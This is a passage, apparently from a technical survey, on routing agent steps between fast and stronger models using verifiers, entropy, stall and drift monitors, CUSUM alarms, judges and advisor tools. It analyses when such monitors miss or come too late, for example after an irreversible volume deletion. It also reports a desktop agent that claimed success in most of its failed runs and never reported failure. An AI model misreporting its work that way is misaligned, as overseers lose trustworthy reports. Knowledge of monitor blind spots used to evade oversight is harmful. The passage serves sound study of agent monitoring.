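The paper concludes that the router needs both verifier scores and uncertainty, since success on ALFWorld collapses when either is removed. But the researchers blanked the features without retraining the network. The router reached 97.9% on ALFWorld with verifier scores alone, but only 62.6% with verifier scores and every other feature except entropy. Extra information shouldn't make a properly trained router that much worse, so the collapse probably comes from giving the network inputs unlike any it saw in training.

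Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so the researchers also tested the router without entropy features. Averaged over the four fast models, this version reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 90.9% on TerminalBench, compared with 98.2% and 93.3% for the full router. This result also suggests that entropy helps a little, and more on shell tasks than on household ones.

The verifier's contribution on TerminalBench is harder to explain. Such scores are commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure is scored as riskier than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The verifier's average score had an AUROC of 0.856 on HumanEval+ and about 0.78 on ALFWorld, but only 0.508 on TerminalBench. Yet verifier features alone gave 94.8% success on TerminalBench. Perhaps the gap between the best and worst candidates carries information that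 the average loses.

### Confident and wrong

Token entropy measures how sure a model is of its next words given what it has read, not whether what it has read is true or complete. Suppose an ALFWorld agent is looking for a mug, and a disturbance removes the line that lists the mug in a drawer. The model then gives a high probability to trying the next drawer, which is sensible given the text that remains. The verifier's input also lacks that line, but the verifier gives lower scores to repeated moves, which tend to accumulate when an agent keeps searching the same places.

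Tool results can also make a model more certain without making it more correct. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured entropy as models solved mathematics and science problems and found that entropy often fell after a tool returned its output, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long, incorrect runs had low entropy on average.

A delete command is especially likely to look certain because much of it is fixed syntax and the model copies the volume's identifier from an earlier listing. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) lists fixed formatting and copied arguments among the problems with token-level entropy, and measures entropy over the choice of tool instead. That removes the distortion, but the paper warns that a confident choice of tool doesn't show that the agent is behaving correctly. An agent that has chosen the wrong volume will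 be as sure that deletion is the next step as one that has chosen the right volume.

High entropy is ambiguous too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model may be undecided between equally good actions, such as two commands that list the same files. Adding up the entropy of every step therefore doesn't give the probability that the run will succeed.

A router that averages entropy over all the tokens of a step loses part of the signal. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) examined 500 coding trajectories, half of which failed. Entropy was high while the model reasoned and dropped sharply when it began to write the action. The difference in entropy between failures and successes had opposite signs in the reasoning and the action, so pooling the two partly hides it.

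In the most realistic test, token log-probabilities added no information about failure beyond the length of the run. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, and it failed 71 of them. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average, and the number of output tokens alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.802. These results come from one agent, but its model is much stronger than the small ones that Hemadri and colleagues tested.

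Younesi found that token uncertainty alone gave only a weak signal for individual actions, with an AUROC of 0.565 compared with 0.829 for all features together. Token uncertainty was better calibrated, however, with an average calibration error of 0.078 against 0.212. A score can be well calibrated and still not help decide which steps to escalate. For example, a router that gave every step the average failure rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between steps.

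*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that, halfway through long runs, a model's stated confidence barely separated failures from successes. It became more informative near the end, but by then most of the steps worth escalating have already run.

### Routing the steps of a mathematical solution

Uncertainty and verifier scores predict failure better in mathematics, where errors come from the model's own reasoning rather than from misleading tool output. STEER, the method in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, uses confidence alone. It averages each token's largest logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) over the mathematical expressions in a step. Across a batch of problems, these averages form two overlapping clusters, one of confident steps and one of unconfident steps, and STEER fits a bell curve to each. If a step probably doesn't belong to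 the confident cluster, the larger model writes the next step.

With Google's Gemma 3 models, STEER scored 85.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 84.4% for the larger model alone, and used 23% less computation. With Qwen models on AIME, a harder competition, accuracy rose from 8.33% to 10.0%, or two more questions out of 120, with 48% less computation. The paper's headline result presents this as a 20% relative gain in accuracy.

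Confidence worked less well outside mathematics. On three benchmarks of planning, question answering and logic, STEER with Gemma models averaged 58.0%, compared with 63.4% for the larger model. The gap was 6.2 points on planning, which is the closest of the three to what agents do.

TRIM uses a verifier instead. Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write solutions one step at a time, while a process reward model (a model trained to judge individual reasoning steps) scored each step. If the score was too low, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote that step, and the small model carried on from there. They tried three ways of deciding when to call Claude:

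- A threshold on the score of the current step.
- A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which also considers the lowest earlier score and the step's length and position.
- A planner that treats the scores as noisy evidence about whether the solution is correct so far, has just gone wrong, or is already beyond repair.

The comparison measured how many tokens Claude had to write to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models, as a percentage of the tokens it would write alone. On MATH-500, the threshold needed 25%, the trained policy 17% and the planner 18%, while the best router that assigned whole questions needed 54%. On AIME, the three methods needed 43%, 38% and 28%, and the best whole-question router needed 81%.

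At one threshold setting, the small model solved 58 MATH-500 problems with Claude's help that it had failed alone, and 47 of them took only one or two rewritten steps. Letting Claude finish the solution after the first low score was less efficient, needing 39% of its tokens instead of 25%.

The simple threshold depends heavily on a good verifier. When Kapoor and colleagues degraded the verifier's scores, the threshold's token share on another set of competition problems rose from 47% to 83%, while the trained policy still needed only about 45%. A verifier can also work less well with models it wasn't trained on. In the STEER experiments, a rival method with a verifier trained on Qwen's mathematics models was more accurate than STEER with those models, but less accurate with Gemma.

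### Why an executed action is different

In mathematics, the difficult steps are largely the high-stakes ones, because an uncorrected wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer and every wrong answer is equally bad. TRIM can therefore find "critical" steps, meaning those likely to derail a solution, by looking for likely errors. An agent's errors vary far more in how much harm they do, so finding the likely ones is not enough.

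A mathematical step is also easier to check than an agent's action, because most of what a verifier needs is in the written solution. The lowest step score in a solution predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.84 on AIME. A verifier can't tell from a delete command alone whether the volume holds the only copy of the customer records.

The savings won't carry over directly either. Kapoor and colleagues count only the tokens that the stronger model writes. They estimate that including the tokens it reads would raise the cost by about 20%, but for coding agents, the tokens read account for most of the cost.

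When Claude rewrites a step in TRIM, the bad version has no further effect. An agent can replace an action this cleanly only before running it, which is when the routers of Hemadri and colleagues and Younesi intervene. STEER's timing would be dangerous in an agent because, except at the opening step, a low score changes which model writes the next step but leaves the low-scoring step in place. For example, the agent would carry out a doubtful deletion before the stronger model took over.

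When a solution is beyond repair, TRIM's planner can also leave the remaining steps to the small model, because further mistakes won't make a wrong answer worse. But an agent that can no longer complete its task can still do damage, such as deleting a storage volume, and a router trained to save money on hopeless runs would leave that step to the fast model.

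## Watching for stalls and drift

A router can also check the whole run for signs of trouble, instead of scoring each proposed action separately. The simplest signs are repetition and length, and common agent software already checks for them with fixed rules. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph, a library for building agents, limits a run to 25 steps by default, and OpenHands looks for five patterns of stagnation. Such rules work well on an agent that keeps sending the same command, but they can miss one that loops through slightly different commands or makes steady progress on the wrong thing.

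Wei and colleagues, at Yale and the University of North Carolina, trained two small monitors to catch these cases in agents that operate a computer through its screen. In what they call a progress stall, the agent loops or tries equivalent actions without making progress. In silent semantic drift, each action looks sensible but the agent is no longer pursuing the user's goal, for example because it opened the wrong page. EvoCUA-8B, one of their fast models, took 2.8 times as many steps on average when it failed a task as when it succeeded. For Qwen3-VL-8B the ratio was 2.5. Failed runs also repeated actions more often, but a sizeable share of them ended with the model declaring the task done, and a check for repetition won't catch those.

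### Two monitors

Both monitors are versions of ModernBERT, a text classifier with 149 million parameters, which is small enough to run after every step. The Stuck Monitor reads the rationales and actions the agent wrote at the current step and up to five steps before it. It doesn't read the task, because unproductive repetition looks much the same whatever the goal is. In one example, an agent filling in a spreadsheet writes several times that it keeps clicking on cell A4 without success and should try something else, but it keeps alternating between A4 and A5. When the monitor's score reaches a threshold, the stronger model writes the next step.

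The Milestone Monitor reads the task as well, because whether a step counts as progress depends on the goal. Its job is to pick the moments worth checking, and a stronger model does the checking:

1. The monitor predicts that the current step completes a milestone, such as finding the section of a report where a table has to go.
2. The cascade collects the task, the rationales and actions since the last verified milestone, and two screenshots, one saved at that milestone and one of the current screen.
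3. The stronger model decides whether those steps plausibly advance the task and whether the screen shows what the user intended.
4. If both answers are yes, the current step becomes the new reference point and the fast model carries on. If either is no, the stronger model takes over.

To train the monitors, Wei and colleagues collected 300 trajectories and had GPT-5.2 mark the stuck steps and milestones in each, in five separate passes. A step became a positive example if GPT-5.2 marked it in at least three passes, and a negative example if it marked it in none. They dropped steps marked only once or twice.

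On held-out data, the Stuck Monitor reached an F1 score of 91.5% and the Milestone Monitor 62.0%. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases flagged. About two in five of the Milestone Monitor's flags were wrong (59.4% precision), and it missed about a third of the milestones (64.9% recall). Milestones are partly a matter of opinion, and GPT-5.2 reached only 77.1% when scored against its own labels from other passes. Both monitors' scores are probably too high, because the dropped steps were the ambiguous ones and the researchers chose the version of each monitor that did best on the same held-out data.

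A false milestone flag triggers an unnecessary verification call, and perhaps a needless escalation if the stronger model detects no completed milestone. Missing a milestone is worse, because any drift goes unchecked until the next flagged milestone.

### Success and cost

Wei and colleagues tested four pairs of models on OSWorld and four on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Each cell gives the success rate, then the cost per task.

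| Benchmark | Fast model → stronger model | Fast alone | Cascade | Stronger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | EvoCUA-8B → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% / $0.022 | 55.4% / $0.224 | 58.1% / $0.881 |
| OSWorld | EvoCUA-8B → Kimi K2.5 | 43.3% / $0.022 | 58.2% / $0.051 | 60.1% / $0.132 |
| OSWorld | Qwen3-VL-8B → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% / $0.018 | 54.3% / $0.423 | 58.1% / $0.881 |
| OSWorld | Qwen3-VL-8B → Kimi K2.5 | 30.8% / $0.018 | 59.3% / $0.078 | 60.1% / $0.132 |
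| WebArena | gpt-oss-20b → GPT-5 mini | 37.6% / $0.001 | 51.3% / $0.027 | 55.0% / $0.053 |
| WebArena | gpt-oss-20b → GPT-5.2 | 37.6% / $0.001 | 57.8% / $0.211 | 60.1% / $0.335 |
| WebArena | AgentTrek-32B → GPT-5 mini | 30.3% / $0.005 | 52.3% / $0.028 | 55.0% / $0.053 |
| WebArena | AgentTrek-32B → GPT-5.2 | 30.3% / $0.005 | 58.8% / $0.208 | 60.1% / $0.335 |

Every cascade came within four points of its stronger model. The paper's largest cost saving, 74.6%, came from pairing EvoCUA-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest latency reduction, 45.8%, came from pairing EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5, which cut the average request from 8.3 seconds to 4.5. On WebArena, the cost savings were between 37% and 49%.

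The choice of stronger model mattered more than the cascade did. Kimi K2.5 alone succeeded more often than the cascade of EvoCUA and Sonnet and cost 41% less. A cascade of EvoCUA and Kimi saves 8.1 cents per task compared with Kimi alone but fails 1.9 more tasks in every hundred, so Kimi alone is the better choice if a failed task costs more than about $4.30.

Either monitor alone improved on the fast model, and the two together did best. Wei and colleagues compared their cascade with one that called the stronger model to check progress every three, five or seven steps. On OSWorld, the best fixed interval gave 55.1% success at $0.07 per task, compared with 58.2% at $0.05 for the monitors. On WebArena, it gave 52.5% at $0.24, compared with 58.8% at $0.21. WebArena runs last only about ten steps, so a fixed check can easily come too early or too late. But the fixed-interval version seems to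 have had no Stuck Monitor, so part of the difference may come from detecting stalls rather than from timing the checks well.

A later test with a more capable model in the stronger role was less favourable. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran the released monitors on OSWorld with EvoCUA-8B and Claude Opus 5. The cascade reached 58.4% at $0.28 per task, while Opus 5 alone reached 72.9% at $0.51. The two EvoCUA cascades in the original experiments closed 82% and 89% of the gap between the fast model and the stronger one, but the cascade with Opus 5 closed only about 53%. Sending a random 45% of tasks to Opus 5 gave 60.0% at $0.30, so the monitors did little to identify where the stronger model would help. This reproduction came from a rival team, and tuning the thresholds for the new pair might have improved the result. Still, it suggests that a cascade that nearly matches a mid-range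 model won't come as close to matching a much better one.

### One step too late

The Stuck Monitor scores step t after the fast model has written its action, and a high score changes the model at step t + 1. By then, the action at step t has already run. The milestone check comes even later because it compares the screen before and after.

In the cloud-storage task, neither monitor is likely to react to the wrong deletion, even after it happens. An agent that deletes a volume on the first attempt isn't stuck. The deletion may count as a milestone, but the verifier would then get one screenshot with the volume in the list and one without it, showing the change the agent intended. Nothing on the screen would show that the customer records were gone.

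The monitors can still help before that point. Suppose the agent has opened the storage page of the wrong account. If the Milestone Monitor flags the arrival at that page, the verifier can catch the mistake before the agent deletes anything. The Stuck Monitor can also help, because an agent that keeps failing tends to try other approaches, and one of them may be destructive. Switching models early leaves fewer steps in which the fast model could do damage. Wei and colleagues didn't measure either benefit, because their benchmarks record only whether the task succeeded.

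Whether a check comes before the dangerous step is partly luck. GPT-5.2 was instructed to label milestones at least three steps apart, and for short tasks of five or six steps it was allowed to mark just the last step. A monitor trained on these labels may check a short task only once, after everything has run. It also checks when the agent seems to have finished something, but the agent often hasn't finished anything just before an irreversible action.

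The timing of a handoff also affects ordinary task success. Wang and colleagues built their own cascade, also called LEASH, which compares the fast model's internal activations with those from its past successes and failures. It succeeded 64.6% of the time on the tasks it escalated most often, at $0.67 per task. When they shuffled the timing of the escalations, the success rate fell to 60.4% and the cost rose to $0.79.

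LEASH can hand a task to the stronger model before the first action if the request and opening screen resemble those of tasks the fast model has failed. Once the fast model has started work, LEASH also hands over only after a worrying action has run. After the handoff, it can stop some of the stronger model's actions before they run. Every three steps, the fast model reads the stronger model's history and proposes an action. If the fast model's activations resemble those from past failures, LEASH discards the stronger model's pending action and makes it decide again with more reasoning. Adding this check raised success from 67.9% to 73.7% for less than a cent per task, but the difference was only 1.6 points on the 131 tasks that both versions escalated. The check still measures difficulty, so it can miss a delete command, which looks easy to the fast model, and it skips two of every three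 steps.

### Alarms from outside the model

The two monitors from Wei and colleagues need labelled examples of trouble, but CURA, the alarm system that Kumar and colleagues tested on 361 OSWorld tasks, is calibrated on successful runs alone. It uses only what the software around the agent can record, such as screenshots, reasoning text, actions, token counts and timings. The one model it runs itself is a small image encoder.

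An outside alarm is useful because the agent seldom admitted failure. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success. In about 9,100 calls, it never used the tool provided for reporting failure.

At each step, CURA computes six signals:

- how often the recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are for that type of action
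- how far the new screen differs from what a successful run would lead to
- the number of tokens written
- how the agent's visits are spread over the screens it has seen
- whether it is still reaching new screens

It measures each signal in standard deviations from its average in successful runs and adds them up, with signs chosen so that a higher total S_t means more risk. A running score W then accumulates the evidence, by a method called CUSUM that statisticians developed for quality control:

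W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, 16.97 at the main setting. If S_t stays at 2, W rises by 1.5 at each step and sets off the alarm at the twelfth. After one odd step followed by normal ones, W falls back towards zero. The alarm therefore detects long struggles well but single mistakes poorly.

Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using successful runs that they had not used to fit the signals. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no more than a set share of successful runs will trigger a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm detects, or whether a run without an alarm is correct or safe. It also no longer holds when conditions change. The false-alarm rate tripled when they applied the same threshold to runs with a stronger planning model.

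| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures detected | Median steps between alarm and end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

When Kumar and colleagues repeatedly held back some successful runs for testing, the detection rates fell to 24%, 41% and 56%. An alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps, calibrated in the same way, detected 18%, 34% and 47%. CURA is better than counting steps, but not by much. At the 10% setting it flagged 30 failures and 19 successes, so about three in five alarms were correct.

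The lead times are measured to the end of the task, not to the harmful action, so they can overstate how early the alarm came. If an agent deleted the wrong volume at step 10, set off the alarm at step 29 and gave up at step 60, the run would count as a detection with 31 steps of lead time.

Detection also depends on how a run fails. At the 10% setting, CURA detected 61% of failures on tasks that involve several applications, where agents tend to struggle for a long time. It detected 22% of failures in the browser and none in the document editor or the media player, though those two had only five failures in total. The missed runs typically ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident claim of success. In one document-editing case, the agent correctly carried out a plan that rested on wrong assumptions about style, so nothing in its behaviour distinguished the run from a successful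 one. An agent that wrongly believes a volume is unused would likewise show no sign of trouble while deleting it.

Kumar and colleagues then used the alarm, at the 20% setting, to call in Claude Opus 5 as a supervisor. The supervisor reads the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen, then adds a short correction or forces a new plan, at most twice. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks with this setup, the alarm went off in 38, and 23 tasks succeeded. Having Opus 5 do the planning from the start in all 70 also led to 23 successes, so the alarm matched that result while sending about half as many tasks to Opus 5. Some of those tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the experiment did not compare the alarm with interventions at random moments. The alarm also interrupted 46 runs that had succeeded before, and eight of those failed the second time. Overall, the share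 of tasks fully solved rose from 80.3% to 84.5%.

Monitors can use even less information than CURA does. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each past run to a sequence of action types, such as search, edit and execute, and builds a map of which type follows which. Given partial coding runs, the map can rank those that will fail above those that will pass. The method takes little compute, and a single map built from four models' runs fitted all four models. But the map keeps little more than the type of each action, so it can't distinguish deleting the right volume from deleting the wrong one.

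### Switchyard's judge and latch

NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing* describes how Switchyard, the company's open-source routing library, uses an ordinary language model as its monitor. Every conversation starts on the fast model, which NVIDIA calls the weak model. From the third turn, the monitor, called the judge, reads the opening messages and up to 14 recent ones, each cut to 300 characters by default, and decides whether the run is in sustained trouble. It checks for repeated errors, loops, drift, false progress and premature claims of completion.

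By default, the router escalates after one positive verdict, but a developer can require more. If two are required, the narrowest window means they must come on consecutive judged turns, while a wider window allows negative verdicts in between. Once the router has enough positive verdicts, it moves the conversation to the stronger model for the rest of the task, and the judge stops running.

The latch stops the router from alternating between the two models and avoids paying for further judging. It suits a run that is going badly overall better than a run with one dangerous step, since escalating a single deletion would commit the rest of the task to the expensive model. By default, the router stores the latch in one process's memory, so if another process picks up the conversation, the latch is lost and the task silently goes back to the weak model.

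LiteLLM, another routing library, uses no latch. Khalil explains in *Auto-Router* that it moves a task to a higher tier when the newest tool call has been repeated, or has failed, at least three times in the last six calls. The escalation ends as soon as the task no longer looks stuck. This is cheaper, but the fast model then handles the next step, which could be a deletion.

Switchyard's timing is better than that of the monitors from Yale and North Carolina. Version 0.2.0, released in August 2026, made escalation a mode of the library's general classifier. Morishige tested it on a conversation full of repeated errors in *I tried NeMo Switchyard v0.2.0 reborn in Rust* (2026). On the turn when the router latched, it discarded the weak model's answer and the stronger model wrote a new one, so a bad action in the first answer would never have run. However, the user sees nothing until the judge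 has decided, and pays for both answers on that turn. If the developer requires two confirmations, the action that triggered the first positive verdict still runs.

Escalation also requires the judge to classify the action as a sign of trouble. When Morishige tested the router, it correctly did not escalate a conversation in which tests kept failing but the fixes were relevant, because the judge's instructions are to ignore isolated failures and not to escalate when unsure. These instructions are sensible for saving money, but they also mean that a smooth run with one irreversible command near the end will probably stay on the weak model.

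The evidence that this router improves results is thin. Tangedipalli and Singh (2026), in *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*, tested it at LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, on 145 tasks with two confirmations required:

| | Accuracy | Cost per run of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Switchyard | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

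NVIDIA reports that the router cut costs by 74% in this test and lost about six points of accuracy, but doesn't give the weak model's own score. The router scored only 2.3 points higher than the weak model at four times the cost, and results varied by about 2.7 points from run to run, so Tangedipalli and Singh conclude they can't say the router beat the weak model. They also note that the tasks were fairly easy for both models, which left the router little room to help. The judge accounted for 21% of the cost because it ran on every turn until a task escalated.

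### When the judge fails

If the judge returns an error or an answer the router can't read, or takes longer than its default limit of five seconds, NVIDIA's software sends the turn to the weak model, according to the escalation router's documentation. The failure doesn't count as a positive verdict or cancel earlier ones. Another router in the same library judges each request by its content. After an error or a low-confidence result, it sends the request to the strong model by default, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Classifier Routing*.

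When the judge fails, sending the step to the weak model makes sense if mistakes do little harm, because an outage then doesn't produce a large bill. When stakes are high, sending it to the strong model makes more sense. With the invented prices used earlier, the default saves $0.098 on the deletion and gives up an expected $20. An outage at the judge's provider would also keep every conversation that hasn't already escalated on the weak model at once. According to the documentation, too small a token allowance makes the judge fail on every turn without any visible error. The system would then appear to work but never escalate.

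Changing the default to the strong model would fix only part of this. In a smooth run, a working judge would still leave the deletion with the weak model, so the user would be better protected during an outage than when the judge was working. The larger problem is that the judge's instructions cover signs of trouble but not the stakes of an action. A safer default would depend on the pending action. If the judge is unavailable, the weak model could go on reading logs, while a command that nobody can undo would go to the stronger model or wait for a person. A simple rule that recognises delete commands before they run could make that choice without the judge.

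## Letting the fast model ask for help

A cascade can let the fast model decide when to escalate a step, instead of relying on a router or an outside monitor. This is easy to build. The fast model has already read the whole trajectory, so getting its judgment takes only a few extra tokens, and nobody has to label past runs to train a classifier. But the judgment comes from the same model that may be getting the step wrong.

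### A progress report at every step

*AgentCollab*, which researchers at Huawei and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University published in March 2026, has the fast model judge its own progress after every step. The large model starts each task by interpreting it, dividing it into parts and planning a strategy. The fast model then takes over. After each step, it summarises what has changed, considers whether the change brings the task closer to completion, and answers true or false.

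A false verdict gives the large model control for a limited number of steps. In the experiments, the limit was

B = min(B_max, 2 + 2l)

where l is the number of false verdicts in a row and B_max is a fixed cap. Below the cap, one false verdict allows up to four large-model steps, and two in a row allow up to six. The large model gives the same kind of verdict on its own steps, and the small model resumes as soon as the large one reports progress or reaches the limit.

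One test question asked for a document that representatives of several nations had signed, with an English copy in a Chinese museum. Working alone, the small model kept returning to the same few treaties and didn't find the document. In the cascade, the small model reported no significant progress. The large model then found an album commemorating the United Nations conference, and the small model finished the task.

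The researchers tested two agents. DeepDiver V2 pairs models with 7 and 38 billion parameters, and WebSailor pairs models with 7 and 32 billion. They tested them on 289 web-research questions in Chinese (BrowseComp-ZH), 866 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 1,000 long writing tasks (WritingBench). For comparison, they adapted RouteLLM and FrugalGPT to choose a model at each step, and ran TRIM, random switching, and two recent methods for research agents (MiroFlow and WeDAS). The table gives DeepDiver's score, then its speed relative to the large model alone.

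| | BrowseComp-ZH | Mathematics | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 18.3% / 1.54× | 8.0% / 3.38× | 4.4 / 3.20× |
| Random switching | 22.3% / 1.12× | 9.2% / 1.33× | 4.2 / 1.29× |
| FrugalGPT | 27.2% / 1.29× | 18.2% / 1.97× | 4.5 / 1.94× |
| RouteLLM | 28.2% / 1.09× | 15.2% / 1.62× | 4.7 / 2.21× |
| TRIM | 29.6% / 1.18× | 20.4% / 2.05× | 4.6 / 1.71× |
| WeDAS | 30.8% / 1.28× | 19.1% / 1.91× | 4.8 / 2.08× |
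| MiroFlow | 31.2% / 1.23× | 18.7% / 1.84× | 4.8 / 2.02× |
| AgentCollab | 33.9% / 1.36× | 21.1% / 2.31× | 5.0 / 2.43× |
| Large model alone | 34.6% / 1.00× | 23.3% / 1.00× | 5.1 / 1.00× |

AgentCollab answered 98 of the 289 web questions correctly, compared with 100 for the large model alone, and took about a quarter less time. It was both faster and more accurate than random switching, so its accuracy probably doesn't come only from using the large model more. Some of the gain may come from the opening plan, though, because the ablations don't test the progress reports without it. The main results measure time but not money.

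WebSailor benefited less from AgentCollab, which scored 22.5% on the web questions, between 14.2% for WebSailor's small model and 25.5% for its large one. On mathematics, TRIM was slightly more accurate than AgentCollab (13.6% compared with 13.3%) but slower.

The small models asked for help often. With DeepDiver, control switched between the models on 45% of step transitions, which works out to about four escalations in a 20-step task. The small models seldom reported progress when there was none, at a rate of about 3% for DeepDiver and 7% for WebSailor. The researchers checked by hand and found that the agents corrected more than 95% of these mistakes one step later.

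The small model gives its verdict only after the step's tools have run. In web research, this one-step delay wastes one search, but a deletion would already have happened. The verdict would probably also be wrong. In the cloud-storage task, deleting the wrong volume frees the space the user asked for, so the small model would report progress.

The small model's ability also limits how much it gains from asking for help. WebSailor's smallest version, with 3 billion parameters, scored 9.7% alone on the web questions, 12.5% with help from the 7-billion-parameter model, and 12.8% with help from the 32-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion and 32-billion pair has the widest gap but closed only a fifth of it, while the 7-billion and 32-billion pair closed nearly three-quarters. This contrasts with the paper's conclusion that collaboration works better when the gap between the models is larger. The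 smallest model may ask at the wrong times or be unable to build on the help it gets, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

### When the advisor tool is called

With Anthropic's advisor tool, released on April 9, 2026, the stronger model only gives advice and the fast model stays in control. The fast model, which Anthropic terms the executor, calls the advisor just as it would call a search tool or a file editor. The call takes no parameters, so the executor can decide when to ask for advice but can't specify a question.

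According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the model tends to call the advisor before it commits to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before it declares a task done. The timing is "model-driven rather than rule-based", and Claude Code has no setting to force or limit calls. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation suggests a system prompt with the same three triggers and a fourth, when the executor is considering a change of approach.

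The triggers don't include irreversible actions, so an executor can follow the suggested prompt exactly and still delete the wrong volume without asking first. It might consult the advisor at the start, before it has opened the access log. After it reads the log, the deletion looks like the obvious next step, and the prompt exempts short tasks from further calls when the latest tool output dictates the next action. The call before completion would come too late, because the prompt has the executor save or commit its work before that call in case the session ends while the advisor is running, and when the work is a deletion, that means deleting the volume before consulting the advisor.

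The closest thing to a stakes trigger is a "hard rule" in an alternative prompt for Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, on coding tasks. The executor must consult the advisor before its first file write, file edit or state-changing shell command, even for a one-line edit. Read-only commands are exempt. Anthropic describes the rule as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment", which is the right idea for a step like the deletion. But the rule covers only the first such action, and a consultation on an earlier turn satisfies it. An agent that consulted the advisor before writing a list of volumes to a file can later run the delete command without consulting it again.

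In Claude Code's documentation, Anthropic suggests having one Opus model review another for high-stakes tasks. This pairing applies to the whole task, and the executor still decides when the review happens.

### Results with an advisor

Anthropic tested the tool at launch on SWE-bench Multilingual, using 300 software problems in nine programming languages. With Opus 4.6 as its advisor, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher than alone, and the cost per task was 11.9% lower. besthub.dev's *How Anthropic’s Advisor Strategy Boosts Sonnet Scores by 2.7%* reports scores of 72.1% alone and 74.8% with the advisor, at $1.09 and $0.96 per task. Adding a second model can lower the total cost if a better plan saves the executor enough steps.

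The two setups also differed in their thinking settings and prompts. Sonnet without the advisor used adaptive thinking, which lets the model determine when to reason at length. Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and used the suggested coding prompt. The prompt may explain part of the gain, and turning off thinking may explain part of the saving.

Haiku's gain is larger and easier to interpret. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. All these runs had thinking turned off, and Haiku did not use the coding prompt. With the advisor, Haiku still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but it cost 85% less per task.

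According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic later found that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of the performance of Fable 5 working alone on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, at 63% of the cost. Sonnet 5 called Fable 5 about once per task. With so few calls, timing matters a great deal, because a call about the opening plan doesn't help with a deletion thirty steps later.

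According to Anthropic's current documentation, the benefit shrinks as the executor's capability approaches the advisor's. The escalation rule predicts this, since a call gains less when the two failure probabilities are closer. The launch results are also consistent with it, as Haiku gained 21.5 points and Sonnet 2.7, although on different benchmarks. A developer who upgrades the executor should test again whether the advisor is still worth paying for.

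### Dangers the model doesn't recognise

A fast model won't escalate a danger it has missed. To detect that it has picked the wrong volume, it would need the information that would have led it to pick the right one. If it misreads the access log as showing that nothing depends on the volume, every signal it could report will be reassuring, because no error recurs, the plan hasn't changed, and the task is nearly finished.

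With the invented prices from the cloud example, giving every deletion to the stronger model cuts the expected loss per deletion from $40 to $20. If the fast model instead asks for help in only one of every ten cases where it is about to delete the wrong volume, and the stronger model still prevents half of the errors it sees, the saving falls from $20 to $2 per deletion. The fast model could also ask before many correct deletions, but those calls would add to the bill without preventing any errors.

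The best evidence for the objection comes from a desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues tested. It claimed success in 64 of its 71 failed runs, acknowledged no problem in 61 of those claims, and never used its option to report failure. Of the other seven failed runs, six ran out of steps and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent's success claims were still right 81% of the time, because it completed most tasks. A weaker agent, with 7 billion parameters, was right in only 45% of its success claims on the same tasks.

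These results don't show that the agent was unaware of trouble. In 59 of the 71 failed runs, its written reasoning contained phrases that suggested difficulty or a change of strategy. In one run it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task done. Much of the problem was therefore that the agent noticed difficulty but didn't act on it, which a better prompt might fix. The other 12 failed runs contained no such phrases and fit the objection more closely.

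Asking for help whenever those phrases appear would not be enough either, because they also appeared in 131 of the 290 successful runs. Under this rule, the fast model would have called the stronger one in 190 runs, fewer than a third of which failed.

Reporting failure is also more drastic than asking for advice, because it ends the task. An agent might ask for advice in situations where it would never give up, and AgentCollab's small models asked for help several times per task. But they had to judge their progress at every step, while the desktop agent had to decide to report failure unprompted. Even requiring a model to judge its progress doesn't help if it believes the deletion is safe.

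### Getting the model to ask

Prompts can make executors ask for help more often, and Anthropic has measured whether that improves results. By default, executors tend to call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks, especially Haiku 4.5. Opus models typically call it at an appropriate rate without extra prompting. So the weakest executor, which has the most to gain from help, may also need the most prompting to ask for it.

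Anthropic tried two remedies. One was a short reminder before the second turn if the executor hadn't yet called the advisor. The other was a stronger system prompt that included a version of the hard rule.

| Change | Executor and tasks | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
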